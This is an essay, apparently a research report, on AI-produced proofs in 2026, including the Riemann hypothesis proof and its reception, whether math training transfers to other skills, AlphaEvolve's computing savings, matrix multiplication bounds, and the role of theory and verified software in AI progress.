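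The shorter versions also make it less likely that the original proof depended on a bug. An argument that exploited a bug would have had to remain through the rewriting, and it would be easier to notice in 76,000 lines.

But short code can still be hard to understand. Each line may do more, and a one-word tactic can stand for a long chain of reasoning. Rubinstein has therefore been writing an account of the ideas, with drafts by Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini. The version of 22 November was 265 pages long and incomplete, because several intermediate results still lacked a proof that researchers could readily follow. McBurnett reports that Rubinstein later released a 45-page outline of the shortened proof. Another mathematician, Jimmie Adriazola, used Claude to write a 73-page account that identifies the steps still taken on trust.

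### Knowing that and knowing why

Mathematicians had believed the Riemann hypothesis long before anyone proved it, so many of them wanted to know why it was true more than they wanted confirmation. "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true," Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician and Lean expert at Imperial College London, said after the announcement (quoted in McBurnett). He had also complained at a Royal Society meeting in October that AI companies were doing only one part of the job.

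Alpöge admitted that he wasn't yet an expert in the parts of the argument that Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense". Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof in this state. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago wrote, "Now the work on RH can begin," and defended Alpöge because the proof gave other mathematicians something to study.

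Their disagreement is partly about what a proof is for. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) argues that finding a proof is only the first of five stages in solving a problem. People must then verify it, explain it clearly, and digest it, which means learning its ideas and using them in their own work. Finally, the result becomes part of the standard theory of its field, often in a more general form and with a better proof. Tao calls this stage canonicalization and considers it the most valuable.

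In the past, mathematicians could treat the number of solved problems as a rough measure of progress because a person who solved a hard problem normally understood the solution, developed new techniques and taught them to students. AI can increase the number of solved problems without doing these things, so the measure becomes misleading.

Tao predicts that proofs will go from scarce to abundant, with machines producing them faster than people can explain, referee or absorb them. If an expert needed a week to read each of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, reading them all would take nearly 14 years of work. More computing power would do little to reduce that time unless machines also did some of the reading.

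Better writing by AI may not be enough either. People often mark a step they found difficult with an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, which warns readers to slow down. Tao fears that AI can polish a proof until its hard steps look as easy as the routine ones. He suggests that authors shouldn't publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. In his view, a proof that nobody can explain is incomplete, even if a computer has checked it.

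By this standard, the Riemann proof was incomplete when Alpöge released it. Tao warned in his essay, based on a lecture he gave four months earlier, in July, that people might soon face a verified proof of a major result that nobody could explain. The Clay Mathematics Institute's rules for its $1 million prize also require more than a formal check. The solution must appear in a qualifying publication, at least two years must pass after that, and mathematicians must generally accept it.

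### Can machines build on theorems nobody understands?

Machines can use such theorems. Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that hundreds of existing theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis. In Lean, each of these takes a proof of the hypothesis as an input. Anyone can now supply Alpöge's proof and remove the condition, without knowing how that proof works.

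Building on a method is harder than citing a result, because a person or machine has to adapt the argument to a new problem. According to McBurnett, the company Axiom extended Alpöge's method to versions of the Riemann hypothesis for whole families of number systems within ten days of the announcement. The extension still depends on three published theorems, which Axiom took as assumptions. It shows that others could reuse parts of the method before mathematicians had absorbed the whole proof, but not how much Axiom's own researchers had to understand.

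Tao gives a reason to think that machines still need people to simplify and organize proofs. AI systems learned mathematics from textbooks and papers in which generations of mathematicians had simplified, generalized and organized earlier results. If machines add millions of lines of disorganized proof and nobody digests them, later systems will have much worse material to learn from. A long proof is also hard to adapt when its main idea is buried among unnecessary steps.

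However, people may not have to do the digesting. Claude helped shorten its own proof by a factor of more than 200 within days, and Ota's system independently chose 38 lemmas that helped a different model prove more theorems. These are modest examples. The length of a proof is easy to measure, but canonicalization also requires finding the right concepts, and nobody knows how to reward that directly. One could test how useful the machine's editing is by giving a prover the lemmas from the shortened Riemann proof and seeing whether it solves more new number theory problems with them than without them.

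What people must check also depends on the kind of AI progress. A prover can keep improving even if nobody reads its proofs, because its training needs only suitable problems and a checker that accepts or rejects its proofs. People who want to use a theorem to design a better AI system need to understand what it says and when its assumptions hold, but they can rely on the checker to verify the proof.

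Even this limited kind of understanding could become a bottleneck. The Riemann hypothesis was easy to match to its formal version because people had stated the question in terms they already knew. If machines state theorems about concepts they defined themselves, people will have to understand those definitions before they can tell what the theorems mean. No kernel can do this for them, and the work will grow with every new layer of machine-made concepts.

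## Does skill at mathematics carry over to other tasks?

In experiments on small language models, practice on mathematics problems has greatly improved their programming and sometimes improved their answers to science questions. It has helped less with open-ended conversation and hardly at all with some logic puzzles. These models are far weaker than the ones that proved the theorems of 2026, so the results may not hold for the strongest systems.

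### Shared habits

A person working on a hard mathematics problem makes a plan, splits the problem into cases, checks each step and goes back when one fails. The same habits help with debugging a program or reading a contract. If training a model on mathematics strengthens these habits, the model should get better at other tasks too.

The words that trained models use provide some evidence for this. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared a model's word choices before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The training mainly changed how readily the model used logical words such as "but" and "so". Training the model to imitate worked solutions instead also changed its use of many words unrelated to the task.

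The ability to check work might also carry over. A reader replying to Jacob Hilton's *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* suggests that if AI systems become superhuman by learning to judge informal proofs reliably, the same method may work for other things that are fairly easy to check, such as software.

### Proofs as programs

For programming, a more precise argument is based on the Curry–Howard correspondence between proofs and programs. Programmers give each piece of data a type, such as "whole number" or "text". *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains that in Lean, a statement is also a type, and a proof of it is an object of that type. Lean checks a proof by checking that the object has the right type.

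For example, Lean accepts both of these:

```lean
def swapPair (p : Nat × String) : String × Nat := ⟨p.2, p.1⟩

theorem swapAnd (A B : Prop) (p : A ∧ B) : B ∧ A := ⟨p.2, p.1⟩
```

The first is a program that takes a number and a piece of text and returns them in the opposite order. The second is the theorem that if "A and B" is true, so is "B and A". A proof of "A and B" is a pair containing a proof of A and a proof of B, so swapping the pair proves the theorem. The code after `:=` is therefore the same in both. Similarly, a proof of "if A then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B.

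A proof that every list of numbers can be put in order is also a sorting program if it shows how to order them. Another reader of Hilton's forecast concludes that a superhuman mathematician would be a superhuman programmer almost by definition.

Skill at proving theorems may not fully carry over to writing software. Many proofs show that something exists without giving a way to find it. According to *Verification of ML Systems via Reparameterization* (2020), Lean marks definitions such as the integral "noncomputable" and does not run them. To keep its logic consistent, Lean also requires the functions it reasons about to stop eventually and to have no side effects, such as printing or reading a file, but ordinary software often reads files, and a web server is meant to keep running.

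Any proof of a theorem shows that the theorem is true, but two programs of the same type can do quite different things. For example, a function that ignores its input and always returns an empty text and the number 0 has the same type as `swapPair`. Ruling it out requires an exact specification of what the program should do, which most software lacks.

Even when a specification exists, a prover trained on mathematics may not do well at verifying software. *VeriSoftBench* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collects 500 statements from 23 projects that use Lean to verify software and related systems. With the relevant definitions supplied, Goedel-Prover-V2, which was trained on competition-style mathematics, proved 5.6% of them, while the general models Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 proved 41.0% and 31.2%. The comparison favours the general models, which could revise each failed proof up to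 three times. But the gap also arises because software proofs depend on long chains of definitions that exist only in one project, while mathematical provers learn to rely on Mathlib.

Harmonic's specialized system Aristotle did much better, proving 69% of an easier set of 100 of these tasks, while Gemini 3 Pro proved 65%. So a specialized prover can handle software, although a difference of four tasks is too small to show which system is better.

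By November 2026, AI agents could handle much larger software proofs. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how coding agents moved the core of CompCert, a C compiler with a proof of its correctness, from the proof assistant Rocq to Lean in six weeks. However, the agents had existing proofs to follow, and the result doesn't show whether their skill came from practice in mathematics or in programming.

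### Why Hilton expects little transfer

Hilton thinks there is a significant possibility that mathematical reasoning carries over to other tasks, and that it may already be doing so. But he expects this to matter less as systems become superhuman, because specialist research depends on finely tuned intuitions about a particular area. For example, a sense of which lemmas about prime numbers are likely to be true won't help anyone run a shop. He also argues that specialized mathematical ability seems to carry over little in people, and that machine-learning systems usually transfer skills less well than people do.

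He thinks companies gain more from the research methods and publicity that work on mathematics produces than from the mathematical skill itself. A better training method can improve a model's legal work even if practice on proofs does not.

One of his readers adds that failure does little harm in mathematics, because a system can discard a bad proof and try again. It can't restart a negotiation it has ruined, so a habit of trying thousands of approaches is much less useful in many other jobs.

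Skill at prose mathematics doesn't even carry over fully to formal proof. *MathAdv* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 had only modest success at writing Lean proofs despite its broad mathematical knowledge. GPT-6 Astra's formalization of the Navier–Stokes proof shows that a newer model can do both, but it doesn't show that one skill led to the other.

### Training on mathematics alone

The most direct test is to train a model only on mathematics and then measure its other skills. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Where and What to Reward?* with Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters. They trained two copies with the same reinforcement learning method. For one, they used 5,000 competition problems and a program that rewarded correct final answers. For the other, they used 5,000 conversational requests and a network trained on human preferences to score the replies.

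| Test (scores in %) | Before training | After mathematics | After conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH500) | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| Harder competition mathematics (AIME) | 7.7 | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 58.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 43.4 | 43.4 | 49.0 |
| Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 |

Practice on mathematics raised the programming score by 24 points, although the problems contained almost no programming. It also improved answers to open-ended requests, but the score was only about half as high as after practice on conversation.

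But conversation practice improved programming just as much, and it improved mathematics almost as much as mathematics practice did, except on the hardest problems. This suggests that reinforcement learning on almost anything would produce some of the apparent transfer from mathematics.

Other experiments from 2026 gave conflicting results on how much mathematics training helps with other tasks. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains*, trained separate copies of two models on mathematics, science, programming, following instructions and using software tools. Training on each of the first three helped with the others, and mathematics training raised the science score by about five points, nearly as much as science training did. Yin and colleagues saw no gain on the same science test, so the effect may depend on the model and the problems. Following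 instructions and using tools had little connection with the other three, and training on them changed the models' weights in almost unrelated directions.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, found mathematics among the least transferable of six subjects. Training on questions about tables raised a model's score at working out what a program does without running it by 14.6 points, while the same amount of training on mathematics raised it by only 5.0. Their models had just 1.7 billion and 3 billion parameters, so this ranking may not hold for larger ones. But it's a reason to doubt that mathematics is the best subject for improving general reasoning.

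Whether training carries over also depends on the subject a model is tested on. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, using 3,000 problems from each of six subjects. The models improved at mathematics, programming and science even when trained on a different subject. Their gains in logic puzzles, tables and predicting what programs do came mainly from training on the same kind of task. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the models had already been trained on so much mathematics, code and science that further training in almost any subject could bring out that knowledge.

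They also tested the models on zebra puzzles, in which the solver uses a list of clues to work out who lives in which house. Two 7-billion-parameter models that other researchers had trained mainly on mathematics scored 1% or less. A model of the same size trained on all six subjects, including these puzzles, scored 39%. Zebra puzzles require only deduction, so if skill at mathematics were a general skill at deduction, the first two models should have done much better.

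Skill gained from harder mathematics may carry over less to other tasks. When Cheng and colleagues replaced a mixed set of mathematics problems with mostly hard ones, the 7-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME competition rose from 15.8% to 21.7%, but its score on short programs fell from 82.3% to 73.1%. Its score on harder programming problems hardly changed. This is a single experiment on a small model, but the case for mathematics as a route to general AI progress relies on AI practising ever harder mathematics.

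### Practice or imitation

The method of training can matter as much as the subject. Huan and colleagues trained two versions of a 14-billion-parameter model on the same mathematics problems. One learned by reinforcement from its own attempts, and the other imitated a stronger model's solutions. Scores on the 2024 AIME rose from 13.0% to 55.7% with reinforcement learning and to 52.0% with imitation.

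The two versions performed differently on other tasks. Reinforcement learning raised the programming score from 29.7% to 40.6%, while imitation lowered it to 21.9%. On a test of following instructions, the version trained by reinforcement learning stayed at about 70%, but the one trained by imitation fell from 69.2% to 42.3%. Huan and colleagues found that imitation changed the model's internal representations and word choices much more than reinforcement learning did, which probably explains why the model lost skills it already had when trained by imitation.

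They summarize the results in a Transferability Index, which is the average percentage gain on a group of tests divided by the average percentage gain in mathematics, multiplied by 100. For reinforcement learning, the index was about 80 for reasoning outside mathematics and 29 for tasks that need little reasoning.

These figures overstate how broad the transfer was, because each depends heavily on one test. A planning score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%, a relative gain of 511%, while the science, programming and healthcare scores gained between 7% and 37%. Without the planning test, the index calculated from the published scores falls from 80 to about 15. The other index falls from 29 to about 5 without one conversation test, on which the score rose from 10.0% to 28.2%.

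Very low starting scores can also mean that a model knows the answers but formats them incorrectly. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), imitation training raised the MATH500 score of a model trained to find counterexamples from 13% to 55%, largely because the model learned to format its answers as the test required. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 65%, and this later gain is better evidence of transfer. Yin and colleagues checked for the same problem on MATH500 and found that formatting errors were rare to begin with, while reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to about 20%.

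### New ability or more reliable ability?

Reinforcement learning may mostly make a model better at using abilities it already has. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with pass@*k*, a measure that gives a model *k* attempts at each problem and counts the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds.

Suppose a model solves a problem in 2% of its attempts, and training raises this to 50%. The improvement is large if the model gets one attempt, but with 256 attempts the untrained model has a 99.4% chance of solving the problem at least once (1 − 0.98²⁵⁶), so training adds almost nothing. If training also makes the model stop using an unusual approach that sometimes solved another problem, the trained model can do worse than the untrained one when both get many attempts.

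Yue and colleagues observed this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the untrained ones overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, an untrained 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version after 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this, because when the researchers read the untrained model's solutions to 25 problems that it rarely got right, 24 of the problems had at least one solution with valid reasoning.

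Later results are mixed. Cheng and colleagues found the same reversal on AIME problems with a 7-billion-parameter model but not with a 32-billion-parameter one. On zebra puzzles, both trained models solved problems that the untrained ones could not. They also showed that the result depends on how much randomness the model uses in its attempts. In 2026, Yin and colleagues found that training still helped at up to 32 attempts, while Wu and colleagues found no difference between the trained and untrained models at 32 attempts.

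Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, extended the range of problems a model can solve. They picked about 20 problems at the edge of its ability, showed it worked solutions from a teacher model, and then used reinforcement learning. After three rounds, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts had risen by an average of 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. But the new ideas came partly from the teacher, so this doesn't show that a model can extend its abilities by practice alone. Yue and colleagues had also found that learning from a stronger model can add new abilities.

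AlphaProof is better evidence that practice can add ability, because its earlier versions couldn't match the final one even with far more search. But it only writes Lean, so its results don't show whether that ability carries over to other tasks.

If practice mainly brings out ability a model already has, practice in mathematics could improve other skills quickly but soon stop helping. In Yin's experiments, most of the gains in mathematics and programming came within the first 1,000 problems, whereas conversation kept improving with more conversational practice. For mathematics to drive AI progress in general, more practice in it would have to keep improving other skills.

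### Cause or result?

The Riemann and Navier–Stokes proofs came from general models. We would expect this if practice on mathematics makes AI more capable in general, but also if general ability makes AI good at mathematics. A model with more computing power and better training data could improve at mathematics, law and planning together, even if its practice on mathematics contributed nothing to the other two.

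There is evidence that training on other subjects improves a model's mathematics. Wu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a mixture of five subjects, with mathematics making up only a quarter of the data. It scored 45.7% on the 2025 AIME, while a copy trained on mathematics alone scored 39.2%. For a smaller model, the difference was less than a point. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter model's MATH500 score rose by about 20 points whichever of four subjects it was trained on.

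Practice in mathematics can also improve programming. Yin's copies started out identical, so the mathematics practice must have caused the 24-point gain in programming. But conversation produced an equal gain, which suggests that the cause was not specific to mathematics.

To separate the two explanations for a strong model, researchers would have to train several copies with the same amount of computing. One would practise mathematics, another would practise other checkable tasks such as programming and puzzles, and a third would practise only conversation. They would then compare the copies on tasks none had practised. If the mathematics copy did best, mathematics would have contributed something that the other practice didn't.

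Researchers would also have to continue the mathematics training up to research level, to see whether the other skills keep improving or level off. Since every language model is trained on a lot of mathematics before reinforcement learning begins, some copies should initially be trained on text without it. Each copy of a leading model would require an expensive training run, so probably only a few companies could do the experiment.

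### Work that no program can check

The newsletter Understanding AI considered two interpretations of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The AI safety advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky called the hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", since people had named it in advance as a warning sign. The newsletter said it was also possible that AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast.

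Hilton had thought it plausible that such a gap would last for several years, with AI still worse than people at most office jobs. His main reason is that feedback on such work is slow and expensive to collect. For example, it may take months to find out whether a business plan works. He expects companies to collect this data eventually, but thinks that building the means to do so could easily put these tasks two to five years or more behind mathematics.

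In 2026, the gap appeared even within mathematics. AI systems were more reliable in Lean than in prose, and mathematicians still had to do much of the work of explaining the Riemann proof. The same systems did both kinds of work, so the difference is unlikely to come from a general lack of ability. This pattern fits Hilton's view that progress depends on how easily a program can check the result.

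Mathematics is harder to compare with office work, because office work lacks a checker, which makes progress difficult to measure as well as to train for. Some of the apparent gap between the two may come from the lack of good tests.

Performance can improve even on tasks without a checker. In Yin's experiment, a network that imitated human preferences raised the score for open-ended requests from 4.3% to 61.2%. But such a network only predicts which reply people will prefer, so it may give a high score to a wedding plan that reads well but would fail in practice.

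The boundary between the two kinds of work can also move. Hilton expects the economy to adapt many tasks to suit AI, though perhaps slowly. One of his readers suggests that some industries build and test prototypes only because that is cheaper than paying a mathematician to work on the problem for ten years. If proofs became cheap, these industries could specify their designs formally and check them by computer. Mathematics would then spread to new kinds of work even if skill at it didn't carry over. This would happen only where people can say exactly what they want.

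## What can mathematics contribute to building better AI?

So far, mathematics has helped AI companies mainly by making computing slightly cheaper and reducing the number of trial runs they need before training a large model. It has rarely determined which design they train. The best-documented savings come from AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves programs by changing them and measuring the results.

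### How AlphaEvolve works

A user gives AlphaEvolve a working program, marks the parts it may change and supplies a second program that scores the results. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop with four steps:

1. AlphaEvolve picks a stored program to improve and a few others as inspiration.
2. A Gemini language model reads these programs with their scores and writes some changes.
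3. AlphaEvolve applies the changes, runs the new program and scores it.
4. It stores the new program with its score and starts again.

The store keeps a variety of programs as well as the best ones, so that the search doesn't settle too early on one approach. Quick tests remove bad programs, and evaluating a promising one can use about 100 hours of computing. When Novikov and colleagues gave the model the original program every time instead of a stored one, the results were worse on both problems they tested.

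The score measures how fast a program runs on the tested inputs. It doesn't prove that the program is fast on other inputs or that it is correct, so Google had to check each result in another way.

| Where Google used it | Reported gain | How Google checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning jobs to machines | Recovers 0.7% of computing capacity | Simulation, then measurements in its data centres |
| Matrix multiplication in Gemini's training | 23% faster, which makes training 1% shorter | Run times on real chips, including new input shapes |
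| Attention, a central step in language models | 32% faster for one model | Random inputs, then expert review |
| An arithmetic circuit in a TPU chip | Fewer unnecessary bits | Circuit verification and review by the designers |

The first of these is a short formula for choosing which machine runs a job. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. One machine has 4 processors and 16 gigabytes free, so the job would take half of each. Another has 4 processors and 64 gigabytes free, so the job would take half the processors but an eighth of the memory. The formula gives the first machine −3 and the second about −4.9, so the job goes to the first, which has the higher score. Choosing this way makes a machine less likely to run out of processors while much of its memory is unused.

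The second result came from a better way to divide large matrices into pieces that suit the chip. Speeding up this one operation by 23% shortened training by only 1%, which implies that the operation took about 5% of the training time and that no speedup of it could have saved more than that. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) says the work took days instead of weeks, while Novikov and colleagues say it replaced several months of engineering.

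These savings are valuable to a company that spends billions on computing, but each one happens only once. Novikov and colleagues call the gains "moderate" and say an improvement takes months to feed back into the next version of AlphaEvolve.

Google has reported larger gains since then. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) says engineers now regularly use the system to design TPUs, and that the payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. The announcement doesn't describe how Klarna measured the speedup or how efficient its training was before, so we can't tell whether other companies could expect the same. The method doesn't depend on Google's software. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems.

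### From 49 multiplications to 48

Neural networks spend much of their computing time multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The ordinary way to multiply two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven, though it requires more additions. The entries can themselves be matrices, so applying his method twice multiplies two 4×4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

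For 56 years, nobody found a method for multiplying 4×4 matrices of real or complex numbers that took fewer than 49 multiplications and could also be applied to matrices split into blocks. AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48 by improving a search program that gradually adjusts a method's coefficients. A measured score guided the search, but the program rounded the coefficients to whole or half numbers, so anyone can prove by algebra that the method is correct.

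AlphaEvolve's algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices uses complex numbers, which take more computation than real ones. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025) presents an equivalent version that uses only fractions.

An engineer multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices can divide each into 16 blocks of size 1,024 × 1,024 and multiply the blocks in the ordinary way. Strassen's method, applied twice, takes 49 block multiplications and 198 block additions. The version from Dumas and colleagues takes 48 block multiplications and 315 additions or similar steps.

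Each block multiplication takes about 2.1 billion operations, while the 117 extra steps take about 0.12 billion together, so the new method needs about 1.9% fewer operations. But the new method is slower if an operation in the extra steps takes more than about 17 times as long as one in a block multiplication. This can easily happen on AI chips, because they have special circuits for matrix multiplication, while most of the time for separate additions goes to fetching data from memory.

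### A better bound that no one can use

Mathematicians usually compare such methods by how fast the work grows with the size of the matrices. If a method multiplies two *n* × *n* matrices in about *n* raised to some power steps, that power is the method's exponent. The ordinary method has an exponent of 3 and Strassen's about 2.807. No method can have an exponent below 2, because the answer has *n*² entries to write down.

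In August 2026, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues lowered the best known upper bound on the matrix multiplication exponent from 2.371339 to 2.371177 (*Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*). For matrices with a million rows, this would save about 0.2% of the work if nothing else changed.

Two months later, OpenAI announced a far larger improvement, to 9/4, or 2.25. If multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices took exactly *n*²·²⁵ operations, matrices with 10,000 rows would need a thousand times fewer operations than with the ordinary method, which takes about *n*³. But the exponent leaves out a constant factor. Suppose a method takes 10³⁰ × *n*²·²⁵ operations. It takes fewer than *n*³ operations only when *n*⁰·⁷⁵ is greater than 10³⁰, so the matrices would need more than 10⁴⁰ rows.

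OpenAI's proof shows that suitable methods exist without constructing one. According to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), it gives "no competitive finite matrix size". In *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, Pass (2026) then gave an explicit method, which he calls "galactic" because its constants are enormous.

Pass's method depends on a way to get slightly more out of multiplying polynomials. To multiply one polynomial by many others, Pass combines the others so that most terms cancel when the results are added, leaving a gap. He then uses the gap for part of one more product. With polynomials of 100 terms, 300 multiplications give 302 results, although one input to each multiplication has to be one term longer. The gain is less than 1%, so the method builds it up by repeating the trick in many variables, which works only for gigantic matrices.

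*Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) proves that no combination of the proof's present ingredients can bring the exponent below 9/4. A new idea could still lower it, or a related idea might lead to a method for matrices of ordinary size. But as it stands, the theorem doesn't make any neural network faster to train, just as the reported disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis doesn't speed up proof search.

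### Deduction and trial in past progress

Better designs and training methods have saved far more computing than faster arithmetic has. By one estimate, they made language model training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out where this gain came from.

Researchers started with a small Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They replaced its modern components with older ones and measured how much more computing it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most components made less than a twofold difference. Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch from an older type of network called an LSTM, predicted a 21.7-fold total gain. When tested together, the changes produced only a 7.9-fold gain.

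The switch from LSTMs to Transformers helped more as the computing budget grew. The Transformer was about 8 times as efficient at reaching an easy target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the computing budgets of 2023 and could account for a total efficiency gain of about 3,400 times. The switch to Transformers and a better rule for balancing model size against training data made up 88% of this gain on a logarithmic scale. The extrapolation is very uncertain because their largest model had only 29 million parameters.

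People found both of these changes largely by trial. The Transformer's designers had reasons for their choices, but they showed that it worked by testing it on translation. Google DeepMind found the rule for balancing size and data, known as Chinchilla, by training more than 400 models. The earlier rule it replaced was wrong partly because it was based on models that were too small. Noam Shazeer, who introduced a component now common in Transformers, offered no explanation for its success and jokingly attributed it to divine benevolence.

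Most of the measured gain appears only at large scale, so a new method may not help much until someone has enough computing power to use it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives another possible explanation, which is that researchers found methods that suit large models because they were building larger and larger ones. If so, past progress is a poor guide to how much they could have improved small models if they had tried.

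### Two partial successes for theory

The rules known as μP (maximal update parametrization) are probably the clearest case of mathematics replacing expensive trials. Engineers training a network must choose a learning rate, which sets how much each step changes the weights. The best rate for a small network is often much too high for a wide one, and repeatedly training a huge network to find the right rate would cost too much.

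Widening a network can make its learning rate too high. Suppose a unit adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight. Every input is 1, and a training step raises every weight by 0.001. With 256 inputs, the total rises by 0.256. With 8,192 inputs, it rises by 8.192, which may be enough to disrupt training. Dividing the learning rate by 32 brings the increase back to 0.256. μP gives rules of this kind for each part of a network, so that a rate that works well in a narrow network also works in a wide one.

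Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues tested the rules in 2022. They tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used its settings for one with 6.7 billion. The larger model did better than the published version of the same size, and the tuning took 7% as much computing as training the larger model once. In 2025, Nolan Dey and colleagues extended the approach to networks of different depths and reported using 12–34% less computing.

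Even so, μP predicts only how the best learning rate should change with model size, so someone still has to find the rate itself by training small models. Proofs have also lagged behind practice. In November 2025, Soufiane Hayou published what he described as the first proof that the best learning rate carries over to wider networks under μP, but it covers only linear networks, which are much simpler than the ones people use.

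Muon, an optimizer that Keller Jordan introduced in 2024, combines deduction and trial more evenly. An optimizer turns measured errors into changes to the weights. The changes to one layer form a matrix, which may have a strong effect in a few directions and hardly any in the others. Muon makes these effects roughly equal, so strengths of 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another both end up close to 1.

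Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse had shown mathematically that an equalized step reduces the error fastest for a given limit on how much a layer's output can change, at least for small steps. But Jordan chose many of the details by experiment, and he showed that Muon was useful by using it to train small language models in record time.

Theory didn't predict how much Muon would help larger models, and measurements of its benefit differ. Moonshot AI reported in 2025 that Muon was about twice as efficient as the standard optimizer. Later that year, Kaiyue Wen and colleagues at Stanford tuned the standard optimizer more carefully and found that the best new optimizers, including Muon, were only about 1.4 times as fast for a model with 100 million parameters and 1.1 times as fast for one with 1.2 billion.

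### What a theory would have to predict

A theory of deep learning would have to predict which of two designs will work better at full size, before anyone trains them, to replace trial runs. Small runs can favor the wrong design. Suppose design A reduces a model's avoidable error by 10% each time the computing budget grows tenfold, while design B reduces it by 12% but starts with 10% more error. B overtakes A only after the budget has grown about 17,000-fold, so anyone who compared them in small runs would choose A.

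Researchers now estimate such rates by training models of several sizes and fitting a curve. A theory would have to derive them from the design and the data, precisely enough to compare designs. If two designs differ by 2% in their final error, a theory accurate to within 5% can't be used to choose between them. A useful theory would also have to connect the error to what people want from a model, such as correct programs or sound advice.

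The data may be the hardest part. Gundlach and colleagues note that theoretical work often attributes the way models improve with size mainly to properties of the data. A mathematician can prove what follows if text has a certain structure, but someone still has to measure whether real text has it, just as Kelly's physicists would still need a collider.

AI mathematicians might still help build such a theory. One commenter on *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* hopes they will let engineers design networks from principles instead of by "brute-force experimentation". But someone would first have to decide what to prove, and researchers don't yet agree on which simplified model of a network to study.

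The famous results of 2026 are weak evidence about whether AI can do this. The ten problems in OpenAI's August announcement ranged from sphere packing to the theory behind new kinds of encryption, but none was about training neural networks. A better test would be to ask an AI system for a theory that predicts the results of training runs nobody has done yet, and then do the runs.

### Checked proofs as training data

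Proofs that Lean has accepted could also be used as training data to improve AI, because they contain no logical mistakes. This matters most on hard problems, where most attempts fail. Suppose a model writes 1,000 proofs and only 100 are correct. Lean will accept only those 100. A grader that judges 95% of proofs correctly will accept 95 of them along with 45 wrong ones, so almost a third of the proofs it accepts will be wrong.

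Companies are trying to produce much more formal proof data. The start-up Math Inc. said in September 2025 that its system Gauss had completed a formal proof of a strong version of the prime number theorem in three weeks, with about 25,000 lines of Lean. Anyone can check the proof. The company also said it aimed to multiply the world's total amount of formal code by 100 to 1,000 within a year.

Training a model on a hundred times as much code may be much less than a hundred times as useful. Many of the new proofs could repeat the same few arguments, or pass Lean's checks in ways that teach little about mathematics. For general models, the benefit also depends on how well skill at proofs carries over to other tasks. Better data has probably helped only modestly in the past. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it improved training efficiency by at most a factor of three, and they consider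 even that estimate highly uncertain.

Programs with measured scores are another possible source of training data. Novikov and colleagues suggest training future Gemini models to produce directly what AlphaEvolve now finds through long searches. The computing used for one search would then give the model a lasting skill, but they describe this as a next step and don't report having done it.

### Verified software

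Hilton expects formal verification, cryptography and programming languages to be among the areas that superhuman mathematical AI would affect most. Verified software comes with a formal proof that it meets an exact specification. Little software has been verified because the proofs take so much work. The operating-system kernel seL4, which researchers verified in 2009, has about 8,700 lines of C code, and its proof has about 200,000. If AI systems can write such proofs with little human effort, as the agents that moved CompCert to Lean suggest, engineers could verify much more software.

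Formal proof could make it safer to let AI systems rewrite the software that trains AI. When AlphaEvolve sped up the attention program, random tests checked each change, but human experts had to confirm that the final version was correct for all inputs. A formal proof could replace that review and let engineers accept many more changes without reading each one.

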